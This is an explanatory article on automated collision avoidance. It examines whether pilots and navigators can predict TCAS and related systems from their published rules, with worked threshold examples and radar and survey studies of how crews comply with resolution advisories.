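# Explicit decision criteria in automated collision avoidance: can operators predict a system from its rules?

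## What is an explicit decision criterion, and what does an operator need to predict?

Automated collision avoidance is the use of computers to keep vehicles from hitting one another. The computer tracks nearby traffic, detects encounters (situations in which two or more vehicles may come dangerously close) and recommends or carries out a manoeuvre. Airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s, and ships, satellites and cars have their own versions. In every encounter, the system must determine whether to act, when, and in which direction. Some systems follow rules and thresholds that engineers set in advance and anyone can read, while others use responses that a computer worked out by optimisation or training, without anyone writing each one down.

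The operator is the pilot, navigator, air traffic controller, satellite operator or driver who carries out, supervises or answers for the avoidance action. An operator who can read the rule may still not know what the machine is about to do, because inferring the action from the rule takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

### One encounter in numbers

Two aircraft are flying level and straight towards each other at about 8,000 feet, one 300 feet above the other. They are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots. Dividing the range by the closing speed gives 0.0125 hours, or 45 seconds. That is the time left until the closest point of approach, where the two aircraft will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. The distance between them at that point is the miss distance, here 300 feet, all of it vertical.

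The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which most airliners carry, alerts the crew when both the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set values (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). These values vary with altitude, and a US Federal Aviation Administration booklet, hosted by the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, lists them. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the crew gets a traffic advisory, a prompt to look for the other aircraft, at 40 seconds and 850 feet. They get a resolution advisory, an instruction on how to manoeuvre, at 25 seconds and 600 feet.

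So the system issues no advisory at 6 miles. Five seconds later, the range is 5.3 miles, the time is 40 seconds, and the traffic advisory sounds. The resolution advisory follows 15 seconds after that, at 3.3 miles. If the aircraft had been 1,000 feet apart in height, the time would have run down in the same way, but the system would have issued no advisory. The FAA explained in a 2024 presentation that an advisory requires both the horizontal and the vertical test to succeed.

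If the second aircraft is instead half a mile behind the first, on the same heading and 30 knots faster, the same division gives 60 seconds. The time rule therefore produces no alert, although a small turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. To cover such cases, the designers added a distance threshold. At this altitude, a range below 0.55 miles satisfies the horizontal test for a resolution advisory, however slowly the gap is closing. The rule is still readable with this exception.

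An explicit decision criterion is a condition that determines whether or how a system acts, and that is fixed before the encounter and open to inspection. "Under 25 seconds and under 600 feet" is about as explicit as a criterion can be. A risk protocol is a set of such criteria with a specified response for each.

### Rules, costs and learned policies

Written rules are the most direct way to encode a decision. TCAS consists of many if-then statements applied to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. A reader can follow each statement from its condition to its action.

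A cost function works differently. Its designers write down what counts as bad and how bad it is, and a computer searches for the least bad option. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use a ship planner of this kind. It generates candidate paths by changing the autopilot's speed and course, and gives each path p in situation S a total cost:

cost(S, p) = f₁(S, p) + f₂(S, p) + … + f₇(S, p)

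One of the seven terms is the risk of collision with moving obstacles. Two concern the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Two penalise departure from the autopilot's intended speed and course, and two penalise changes from the previous speed and course. The planner picks the path with the lowest total, follows it for five seconds, then repeats the calculation.

Each term has a plain meaning, but a navigator would have to do the arithmetic to find where the ship's choice changes. In an invented example, holding course scores 60, nearly all of it for collision risk. Slowing down scores 17 (9 for risk, 8 for deviation) and turning to starboard scores 18 (4 for risk, 14 for deviation). The ship takes the option with the lowest score, so it slows down. If the other vessel were slightly faster, and the risk score for slowing down rose from 9 to 11, its total would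 be 19 and the ship would turn instead. The function contains no rule such as "turn if the other vessel exceeds a certain speed"; the threshold follows from the scores.

The computer can also do the minimising beforehand. ACAS Xa, the designated successor to TCAS, looks up the cost of each possible advisory in a table its designers computed in advance. The result is an optimised policy, a mapping from situations to actions that is computed by minimising expected cost rather than written rule by rule.

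With a learned policy, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on recorded or simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues describe one such approach, deep reinforcement learning, as often brittle and in need of careful tuning. The finished network may contain nothing that corresponds to a threshold someone chose.

These differ in how much a reader can do with the published logic, not in whether it can be published. A European Union (2025) regulation allows large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS logic (version 7.1) or ACAS Xa. The technical standards include the logic of both systems, as pseudocode for TCAS and as code in the Julia language for ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xa belongs. Someone could publish every number in a neural network too. With a short rule, a reader can work out the action from the situation, and can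 also list the situations that would have caused a given action. With a cost function, the reader usually needs a computer to find the action, and has little beyond trial and error for finding the situations that would have caused it. With a neural network, even finding the action requires running the network.

Inspectable logic, meaning decision logic that a person can read and trace from input to action, is therefore a matter of degree, and written rules are not always the most inspectable. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes TCAS as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. It adds that the parameters are strictly defined, but the logic is so complex that its exact behaviour is difficult to predict in real time. A deterministic system can be hard to predict because prediction also depends on how many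 seconds a person has to think.

### Who has to predict what, and how fast

An airline pilot, who carries out the advisory, needs to foresee whether and when a traffic advisory will turn into an instruction (a resolution advisory), and above all whether that instruction will be to climb or to descend. The traffic advisory nominally comes at most 48 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory at most 35 seconds before, with shorter times at low altitude. Under the FAA's thresholds, the gap between the two is 10 to 15 seconds, which is roughly how long the pilot has to form an expectation. EUROCONTROL warns that a sudden manoeuvre can cut the lead time sharply, and that a resolution advisory may arrive with no traffic advisory before it. TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond five seconds after the instruction. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision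 Avoidance Systems* (2024), the equipment does not alter or diminish the crew's responsibility or authority.

A supervisor with a veto has to predict different things. In the arrangement that Jose and colleagues study, the ship's system proposes a manoeuvre and the navigator either approves it or takes over. The screen already shows which way the ship would go, so the navigator has to predict where the manoeuvre leads and whether the system will stay with it when the traffic changes. There is usually more time at sea. Two ships 6 miles apart and closing at 30 knots have twelve minutes, by the same calculation that gave the aircraft 45 seconds. A late proposal can still use up most of that time, so Jose and colleagues simulated the encounter in advance and gave their explanations before the point of decision.

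Some systems can act without the operator. A car may brake by itself, and an unmanned aircraft with ACAS Xu can optionally respond to its own advisories and then return to course without input from its remote pilot. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the operator may have no time to make a useful prediction, so they need to know beforehand what to expect. The hard part is predicting whether the system will act. While nothing happens, the operator cannot easily tell whether the system has assessed the situation as safe or failed to detect the other vehicle, and waiting to find out uses up the time in which they could have acted.

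Some people have to work around a system that someone else operates. An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may tell one to descend when a cockpit advisory has already told it to climb. EUROCONTROL cautions that an advisory may come before the controller's instruction or shortly after it, even if the pilot complies with the instruction. The controller must judge whether an advisory has started and whether it tells the aircraft to climb or descend. But the controller has older information than the crew, because the radar picture updates every 4 to 10 seconds while the airborne system updates every second, and the pilot cannot always report an advisory in time. Once the crew reports one, controllers must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions. For handling the surrounding consequences, the controllers' guidance page *ACAS* gives no universal rules and recommends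 best judgement.

### Telling the measures apart

Researchers use overlapping words for what goes on in these people's heads, and often measure one thing while discussing another.

| Term | Meaning | What tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectable logic | A person can read the logic and trace it from input to action | Give a reader the rules and a case, and ask for the output |
| Display transparency | Information shown during an encounter about what the system perceives, concludes and plans | Check the screen itself, then use situation-awareness questions to see what reached the operator |
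| Operator understanding | Working knowledge of why the system acts | Forecasts with reasons, or spotting an erroneous output |
| Predictability | How often an operator can say correctly, beforehand, whether, when and how the system will act | Stop the encounter, ask for the next action, score the answer |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the system | Rating scales |
| Acceptance | Going along with a particular action | Compliance, or choices to approve or decline |

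To test situation awareness, researchers typically pause a simulation and ask the operator what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Only the last question is close to asking for a prediction, and it may be about what the traffic will do rather than what the system will do.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to over-interpret. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people from a maritime academy and its alumni network, about half of them captains or watch officers. Respondents looked at still images of encounters with the advice of a simulated assistant, then rated statements from 1 to 5. They rated whether the assistant's outputs were "very predictable", but never had to predict one. Answers to that item varied more than answers to most others and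 correlated negatively with the other items, so the researchers reversed its scoring. Perhaps some respondents took "predictable" to mean "tells me nothing I didn't know". The survey can't show whether they did, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat such a rating as a measure of how well operators can predict a system.

Whether operators approve a manoeuvre also doesn't show whether they could have predicted it. In the study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced officers accepted or declined manoeuvres in four recorded scenarios. In one scenario, with two oncoming ships, three of them declined the proposal because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. They may have understood the system and disagreed with it. A pilot can also obey an instruction to climb within seconds and still be surprised by it.

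Nuisance alerts show even more clearly that an operator can predict an alert without accepting it. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules, but the operator judges it unnecessary. These alerts occur on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the normal spacing between aircraft is inside the alerting thresholds. A crew that often flies such an approach could predict the alert accurately and, as EUROCONTROL fears, ignore it.

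Forecasting tests can be confounded by conformance, which is how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. A navigator asked what the system will do may just answer with what a sensible navigator would do. If the system happens to do the same, the navigator scores very well without necessarily knowing anything about the system. A fair test needs encounters in which the system acts differently from a sensible navigator.

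### The case for fixed rules, and the doubt

The strongest argument for explicit criteria is that they make expectations stable. The same situation brings the same response next year, in another aircraft and with another crew, so instructors can teach the response. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* attributes several operational problems during the introduction of airborne systems to deficient crew training. Auditors can also compare what happened with what the rule required. After an accident, investigators can expect to determine whether the threshold or the sensor was wrong, or whether the person departed from the procedure.

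Systems without written rules can share some of these properties. A fixed lookup table also returns the same answer for the same inputs, and both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast data on every resolution advisory for analysts to collect. Written rules differ because a person can, in principle, learn correctly what to expect by reading them, before ever seeing the system act, and this is the part of the claim that needs evidence.

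The main doubt concerns adaptability, or how well a system's decisions suit conditions its designers did not list individually. Katz and colleagues trace the rise in nuisance alerts from TCAS to assumptions about aircraft and traffic density that suited the 1990s. They also connect its reliance on fixed projections to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with the TCAS advisory. Optimised systems can have the same problem, because an optimised table depends on a model of aircraft behaviour that can also be wrong. But rules are particularly hard to repair, because any change to the TCAS logic or its parameters can have far-reaching effects on collision risk and alert rates that even the engineers struggle to foresee. Repairs also accumulate, and while the distance floor for slow overtaking is easy to learn, the FAA's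 booklet mentions "numerous special conditions" throughout the logic and omits them as beyond its scope.

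## How does a rule-based system decide, and why can its pilots still be surprised?

TCAS II, the version of TCAS that issues resolution advisories, tests about once a second whether any aircraft it tracks is a threat. If one is, it picks a direction and then a strength for the manoeuvre. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so TCAS is a good test of how well a person can predict a system from its rules.

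### From a radio reply to an alert

TCAS sends radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft (the units that also answer air traffic control radar) reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the range. From successive replies, TCAS calculates how fast the range is shrinking and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. It then projects both flight paths in straight lines, on the assumption that neither aircraft will change speed or direction.

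TCAS doesn't simply divide range by closing speed. The formula that EUROCONTROL describes includes a correction:

time = (r − D²/r) / v

Here r is the range, v is the closing speed and D is the distance floor that catches slow overtaking. At long range, D²/r is tiny, so the formula is nearly r/v. When r falls to D, the numerator is zero, so the test succeeds however slowly the aircraft are closing. The designers combined two rules into one formula, which is neat but harder to do in your head.

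If the range test succeeds, TCAS runs an altitude test. This succeeds if the aircraft are already within a set height of each other, or if they will reach the same altitude within a set time. The thresholds grow with altitude, as the FAA booklet on SKYbrary shows:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Distance floor D (nautical miles) | Height threshold (feet) | Required separation (feet) |
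| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 above ground | 20 | none | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350 above ground to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

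The last three columns apply to resolution advisories. The required separation is the vertical gap that TCAS aims for at closest approach, and TCAS uses it only when choosing a manoeuvre.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 200 feet apart in height and 4 nautical miles apart in range, and closing at 480 knots. They meet the altitude test in every band that allows a resolution advisory, so only the time matters. Plain division of range by closing speed gives 30 seconds.

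At 8,000 feet, the corrected time is 29.4 seconds and the threshold is 25, so the system has not yet issued a resolution advisory, which is the instruction to manoeuvre. The pilot has already had a traffic advisory, and the resolution advisory will come in about four seconds, at 3.4 miles. At 25,000 feet, the corrected time is 27.7 seconds and the threshold is 35, so the resolution advisory came about seven seconds ago, at 4.9 miles.

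At 15,000 feet, plain division gives exactly 30 seconds, which is the threshold. The correction reduces the time to 28.8 seconds, so the advisory began about a second ago. A pilot who had memorised the table but not the formula would expect it slightly too late.

### Up or down, and how hard

Once TCAS has declared the other aircraft a threat, it chooses whether to advise a climb or a descent. It projects a standard climb and descent, each at 1,500 feet a minute after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and compares the vertical gaps they would leave at closest approach.

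Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 8,000 feet and the intruder (the other aircraft) is level 200 feet above it, with 25 seconds left before their closest approach. After the delay, 20 seconds remain, enough for the aircraft to move 500 feet at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). Descending adds those 500 feet to the existing gap, for a separation of 700 feet. Climbing uses the first 200 feet to reach the intruder's altitude, which leaves a separation of 300 feet. TCAS therefore selects a descent. The real calculation also allows about three seconds for the aircraft to reach its new vertical speed, which reduces both separations by about 40 feet but doesn't change the result.

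TCAS then selects the weakest instruction in that direction that still gives the required separation, here 350 feet. "Do not climb" would leave only 200 feet. The next instruction on the list is to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, so the pilot gets that one, even though it gives a projected separation of 700 feet.

TCAS uses the 700-foot figure only to choose the direction, and the aircraft will probably never reach that separation. When the gap reaches 350 feet, about 12 seconds after the instruction, TCAS weakens the advisory to "Level off". Allowing for the pilot's reaction, the two aircraft might pass 400 to 500 feet apart.

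Small changes to this encounter give quite different instructions. If the intruder were 400 feet above instead of 200, "do not climb" would satisfy the 350-foot requirement at 8,000 feet, and the pilot could stay level. At 25,000 feet, the requirement is 600 feet, so the same 400-foot gap would trigger an instruction to descend.

The rule for choosing a direction also has an exception. TCAS normally avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude, even when crossing would give a larger gap. Suppose the intruder is 500 feet above and descending at 1,440 feet a minute. In 25 seconds it will be 100 feet below the first aircraft's present altitude. Climbing would then give about 600 feet of separation and descending about 400. TCAS instructs the pilot to descend, in the same direction as the intruder, because 400 feet meets the requirement without crossing. Someone who had learned "TCAS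 picks the larger gap" would expect a climb. If descending had given only 300 feet, the instruction would have been to climb through the intruder's altitude.

TCAS can also revise its choice, because it repeats its projection every second. In the example of the two level aircraft, if the intruder starts to descend at 1,500 feet a minute just as the first aircraft does, the gap stays at 200 feet. TCAS can then increase the required descent to 2,500 feet a minute, with an expected pilot response time of two and a half seconds. If it does so with 13 seconds left, the extra speed adds about 175 feet and brings the projected gap to 375. If a stronger descent wouldn't be enough, TCAS can reverse the instruction, and the pilot hears "Climb, climb NOW". It can strengthen an instruction at once, but must generally wait at least five seconds before reversing it and ten before weakening it.

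### What the pilot cannot see

Pilots don't have all the numbers used in the calculations so far. TCAS generates alerts from range, closing speed, altitude and vertical speed, and a pilot would have to estimate two of these from a moving symbol on the traffic display. The display shows the other aircraft's position, including its bearing, but TCAS does not use bearing to generate an alert.

The computer's numbers can also be out of date. TCAS estimates vertical speed by timing how long the other aircraft takes to pass from one reported altitude step to the next. Some transponders report in 25-foot steps and others in 100-foot steps. According to EUROCONTROL, about a quarter of the aircraft that radars pick up use 100-foot steps. An aircraft descending at 600 feet a minute takes ten seconds to cross a 100-foot step. If it levels off just after a report, several seconds may pass before the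 next step is overdue and TCAS can detect the change. The pilot may see through the windscreen that the other aircraft has levelled off while TCAS is still projecting a descent. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS withholds the resolution advisory altogether when a track is very uncertain.

A pilot's own turn can change whether an alert occurs. To avoid needless advisories, TCAS suppresses them when it has a reliable estimate that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally, which at 8,000 feet means 0.55 miles. Two aircraft on course to pass a mile apart would get no resolution advisory, even 20 seconds before they pass and at almost the same height. If either aircraft starts to turn, TCAS treats the estimate as unreliable and stops suppressing advisories on that basis, so one can appear that the same rules had suppressed a moment earlier.

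Other exceptions depend on the aircraft's altitude and configuration. Below 1,450 feet above the ground, TCAS stops telling pilots to increase a descent. Below 1,100 feet it stops telling them to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it issues no resolution advisories at all. An aircraft already following a descent instruction when it passes 1,100 feet gets "do not climb" instead. At high altitude, or with certain flap and landing-gear settings, an aircraft may be unable to climb fast enough, so installers can configure the equipment to leave out climb instructions. According to the FAA booklet on SKYbrary, they can use either wiring in the connector or a live input from the flight management computer. Pilots of two aircraft running the same published logic can therefore get different instructions in the same encounter.

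Each of these rules is clear on its own, but to predict an instruction, a pilot has to know which rules are active, and one rule can affect whether another applies. For example, if a rule removes "descend", TCAS has to choose among the remaining instructions. The best of those may involve crossing the intruder's altitude, which brings in the rules on crossing. Pilots will not work through this in the time between the traffic advisory and the instruction.

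This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show how often they happen. Many encounters may be easy to predict. In the first example, with the intruder clearly above and both aircraft level, a pilot who expected "descend" would be right without knowing any of the exceptions. Prediction is difficult when the aircraft are close to a threshold, changing altitude or turning.

### When the other aircraft has TCAS too

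If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. A unit that has selected "climb" sends a message that restricts the other to downward instructions.

Katz and colleagues summarise this as a leader and a follower. The aircraft with the lower transponder address (its identification number) chooses, and the other picks something compatible. Under the more detailed rule in the FAA booklet, one aircraft usually declares the threat slightly before the other, and that aircraft chooses the direction. The address decides only when both declare the threat at the same moment and select the same direction. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice without waiting the usual five seconds. A pilot's climb instruction can therefore change to a descent almost at once because of an identification number unrelated to either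 aircraft's position.

The other aircraft can also affect whether an alert occurs. When two aircraft with TCAS meet, both use the time threshold of the one with the higher sensitivity setting, normally the one in the higher altitude band. Suppose one is at 9,900 feet and the other at 10,100, again 4 miles apart and closing at 480 knots. Based on its own altitude, the lower aircraft would use a 25-second threshold, and its pilot would hear nothing for another four seconds. But because the higher aircraft is in the 30-second band, the lower one also uses 30 seconds, and the advisory has already begun. If the higher aircraft had a transponder but no TCAS, the lower one would use 25 seconds. The required separation still depends on each aircraft's own altitude.

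The range test and the altitude test must normally both succeed before the system issues an instruction. If the other aircraft has sent a message that it intends to cross altitudes, however, the range test alone is enough. A pilot could correctly conclude that the height difference was outside the threshold and still receive an instruction.

A pilot cannot reliably infer the other crew's instruction from their own. EUROCONTROL reports that in 80% of cases only one aircraft of the pair receives a resolution advisory, and in 16% both do. The remaining 4% involve a threat without TCAS. So a pilot told to descend will usually be meeting a crew that has not been told to climb.

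### Why the rules are hard to repair

Despite these complications, the rules appear to prevent most of the collisions they are meant to. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond to their advisories. These estimates come from modelling and simulation, so they depend on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones and on what the simulated pilots do. The FAA's safety studies also found that TCAS would cause some near collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%.

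The drawback has been nuisance alerts, many of which result from the straight-line projection. For example, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards 11,000 feet, where its controller has told it to level off. Another is flying level at 12,000 feet, and the two are close enough horizontally for the range test to succeed. TCAS works independently of the navigation equipment and of air traffic control, so its calculation doesn't include the 11,000-foot limit. At 10,500 feet, the climbing aircraft is 1,500 feet below the other and would reach its altitude in 30 seconds at the current rate, so TCAS issues a resolution advisory telling the pilot to level off, which the pilot was already going to do ten seconds later.

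The designers added a rule that partly addresses this case. An aircraft in level flight uses a shorter limit for the time to reach the same altitude, 22 seconds in this band, so it would get no advisory until the other aircraft had climbed to 10,900 feet. By then the climbing aircraft should be visibly levelling off. The rule spares the level aircraft's crew an unnecessary alert, but the climbing crew still gets one because the computer has no data on the assigned altitude.

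More traffic means more encounters like this. The designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, the highest density they expected over the following 20 years. The increase in nuisance alerts that Katz and colleagues describe has been worst around busy airports, where some pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight.

Raising the thresholds everywhere would give more warning but cause more nuisance alerts. To allow for local conditions, the designers included a command that ground stations could send to change an aircraft's sensitivity. One intended use was approaches to high-elevation airports. An aircraft 3,000 feet above a sea-level runway uses a 20-second threshold, but at the same height above a runway at 6,000 feet it uses 25 seconds, because at that height above the ground TCAS selects its altitude band from pressure altitude. EUROCONTROL explains that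 nobody put the command into service because it was too complex, the ground radars didn't support it and there were no agreed procedures.

Revisions to the logic itself show how one repair leads to another. Early studies of radar data had suggested that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet to resolve an advisory. When the FAA evaluated version 6.04a in service, aircraft were often moving much further and disrupting controllers' plans. The designers therefore added a rule in version 7.0 (1997) that when aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other but were still well separated, TCAS would first tell them to limit their vertical speed instead of reversing it. But version 7.0 announced such limits with the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots adjusted it the wrong way. Version 7.1 (2008) replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off"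 and always requires level flight, even where a gentler limit would be enough. The designers accepted some extra disruption in order to give pilots an instruction they would understand.

The rule for reversals also had to be revised. Version 7.0 made it possible to reverse an instruction when both aircraft had TCAS, but TCAS didn't do so if the two aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other. This can happen when one crew follows its advisory and the other doesn't, as in the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL counts eight more occurrences in European airspace in the five years after the collision. Version 7.1 added logic to detect the situation.

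Katz and colleagues say such knock-on effects are why even a small change to TCAS needs extensive analysis before approval. For version 7.1, that analysis included *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009), a study for the FAA at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that used computer-generated encounters. Tests of this kind vary the aircraft's vertical speeds, accelerations and miss distances to look for the worst cases.

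Revisions also make earlier knowledge obsolete, sometimes without the pilot noticing. *TCAS II version 7.1* calls the improved reversal logic "transparent to flight crews", meaning that crews have no new display or procedure to learn. In some encounters, however, they will get an instruction that the previous version would not have given. Aircraft also don't all change at once. In 2025, EUROCONTROL noted that US rules still allowed version 7.0 on many aircraft and 6.04a on some. When two aircraft with TCAS meet, the one with the lower address can start a reversal only if it has version 7.0 or later. A pilot with the newest equipment may therefore be left with the first instruction because the other aircraft has older software and a lower address.

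## Do pilots respond as the published logic assumes?

TCAS bases its projections on a standard pilot who, after the five-second delay, accelerates vertically at a quarter of g to the instructed rate and then holds it. If a real crew responds differently, the aircraft may never reach the projected separation, and the other crew may get a new instruction as a result.

Crews get little practice responding to resolution advisories in flight. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours in busy western and central European airspace. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Most of what pilots know about the system must therefore come from manuals and simulators.

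### What the radar recorded

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL studied how crews respond to advisories, using 12 months of radar recordings that cover more than nine million flight hours. The recordings include the aircraft's vertical speed and each advisory, which the transponder reports to the ground. The analysts excluded advisories shorter than eight seconds, because the crew might have had no chance to respond. They also excluded one preventive type because they couldn't judge compliance without its vertical-speed limit, which the radar message omits. This left 1,032 first advisories.

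The first analysis, called Method A, applied the industry's guidance literally. A crew "followed" the advisory if the aircraft had the required vertical rate after eight seconds. If the change was too weak, the crew had "not followed" it. If the aircraft was moving vertically in the wrong direction, the response was "opposite", and if it exceeded the required rate, "excessive". Crews followed 38% of advisories, did not follow 24%, and flew 34% in the opposite direction. The remaining responses were excessive.

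The test behind the 34% is too strict for an aircraft that is already climbing or descending fast. For example, an aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, close to the average in these encounters, when the instruction to level off arrives. The standard pilot waits five seconds and then has three seconds to slow the climb, which removes about 1,450 feet a minute. A pilot who responds exactly as the logic assumes is therefore still climbing at 650 feet a minute at the eight-second mark, and fails the test. In 2020 the analysts took the 34% at face value and wrote that many crews had increased their vertical rate when told to reduce it.

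Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised Method B, which works out how far the standard pilot could have changed the vertical rate by then and allows a tolerance of 300 feet a minute. It counts a response as opposite only if the rate changed in the wrong direction. The opposite responses almost disappear:

| Advisory | Followed at 8 s (A) | Followed at 12 s (A) | Followed at 8 s (B) | Opposite at 8 s (A) | Opposite at 8 s (B) |
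| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off from a descent | 42% | 68% | 69% | 41% | 0% |
| Level off from a climb | 44% | 58% | 62% | 43% | 0% |
| All types | 38% | 55% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

At 12 seconds the two methods give nearly the same result, with 55% of advisories followed under A and 54% under B. By then the standard pilot has had seven seconds to change the vertical rate, which is enough to go from a normal descent to a normal climb, so the strict test is fair to nearly everyone. The most defensible single estimate is therefore that crews fly a little over half of these advisories as the logic assumes.

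Reported failure rates still vary because people count different things. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote that crews flew "almost a third" of advisories incorrectly at 12 seconds. Their figures are 16% too weak and 18% opposite, which add up to slightly more than a third. They left out another 11% that were excessive. Including those gives a failure rate of 45%, in line with the "more than 40%" that Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes.

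Compliance also differed widely by type of instruction, which the averages don't show. Level-off instructions made up about two-thirds of the total, and most crews followed them, though sometimes late. Crews followed only about a third of climb and descend instructions at best. Many of the others moved the right way but too gently, and nearly a quarter made no detectable response at eight seconds. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight. Of the 38 that received an instruction to climb or descend, two followed the instruction and 24 made no measurable response. The sample is small, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

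Among aircraft that passed within a nautical mile of each other, the average vertical separation was 393 feet when crews followed a descend instruction and 250 feet when they did not respond. For climb instructions, the averages were 625 and 297 feet. One would expect more separation when crews follow instructions, but only seven crews in this comparison did, so the exact figures are unreliable. In one encounter where the crew didn't follow a climb instruction, the vertical separation was 24 feet.

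Crews also had trouble easing off when instructed, and kept too much vertical speed after 63 of 138 second advisories to level off. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots hesitated to give up a manoeuvre that was creating space between the aircraft.

None of this measures prediction, because radar can't reveal what a crew expected. Nor did Michalski and Drozdowski look into the reasons.

### Why pilots reported only 11%

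EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) gives an earlier and much lower estimate, based on an online survey of 3,800 pilots. Of these, 1,321 reported a total of at least 2,048 resolution advisories over five years, and 194 recalled one or more that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. Not all of the 194 said how many, so the analysts scaled up from the answers they had to an estimate of 229 such events, or 11% of the 2,048.

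The estimate could be off in either direction. The analysts counted "three or more" advisories as three, which makes the denominator too small and the percentage too high. Pilots may also be reluctant to report a breach of procedure, which would make the percentage too low. But the main reason for the gap seems to be that radar records different things from what pilots notice.

*TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski's presentation of the survey, breaks down what pilots did when they didn't follow an advisory: 46% made no manoeuvre, 35% did less than the instruction required, 13% did more, and 6% went the opposite way. Applied to the 11% of advisories not followed, these shares mean that pilots made no manoeuvre in about 5% of all advisories and an opposite one in under 1%. Method B's radar figures at 12 seconds are 6% and 1%. The two sources therefore nearly agree about the failures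 a pilot would remember. They differ on weak responses (about 4% in the survey and 28% on radar) and excessive ones (between 1% and 2% in the survey and 11% on radar). A pilot who climbed at 1,000 feet a minute instead of 1,500 probably remembers having followed the instruction.

Some of this agreement may be luck, because the two samples differ. The survey was worldwide and included very short advisories, which the radar study left out. The survey also leaned towards low altitudes, with 46% of its unfollowed advisories occurring below 3,000 feet, compared with 3% of the corrective advisories in the radar data. Still, the explanation is better than supposing that pilots hid most of their failures.

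### Why crews depart from an instruction

Pilots who did not follow an advisory most often said that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it by eye. The SKYbrary article *TCAS RA Survey* (2022) attributes 45% of unfollowed advisories to this reason, 15% to advisories that ended too soon, and 11% to closeness to the ground. It counts about 38% of all these cases as possibly legitimate, but does not accept visual contact as a legitimate reason.

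One encounter in the EUROCONTROL study shows why. The crew of a business jet descending to land could see a small Cessna ahead and ignored an instruction to climb. They hadn't realised that the Cessna was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Obeying the instruction would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also warned, in a bulletin reported by FlightGlobal, that a crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft. It asked operators to make sure that their flight manuals gave "no credit" for seeing the traffic.

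Visual contact can't be the whole explanation, though. It should reduce compliance most at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly and are easier to see. But under Method A, crews followed 16% of climb instructions between 3,000 and 10,000 feet and 14% above 29,000 feet.

Nuisance alerts are a more plausible cause with level-off instructions. These advisories typically go to a crew that already intends to level off at its assigned altitude, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots wait until they reach that altitude, and many of the late responses fit it. In the few close encounters where the instruction was to stop climbing, the "opposite" responders passed further from the other aircraft than those who followed the instruction (872 feet against 615), because they were going to level off safely anyway.

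Such a crew may predict its own flight path better than TCAS does. But it can't be sure what the other aircraft will do, and its own response is now harder for everyone else to predict. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, has proposed a way to prevent some of these alerts. According to FlightGlobal, it wants controllers to stop telling pilots to hold a vertical rate all the way to the assigned level unless necessary, so that crews can reduce their climb or descent rate earlier.

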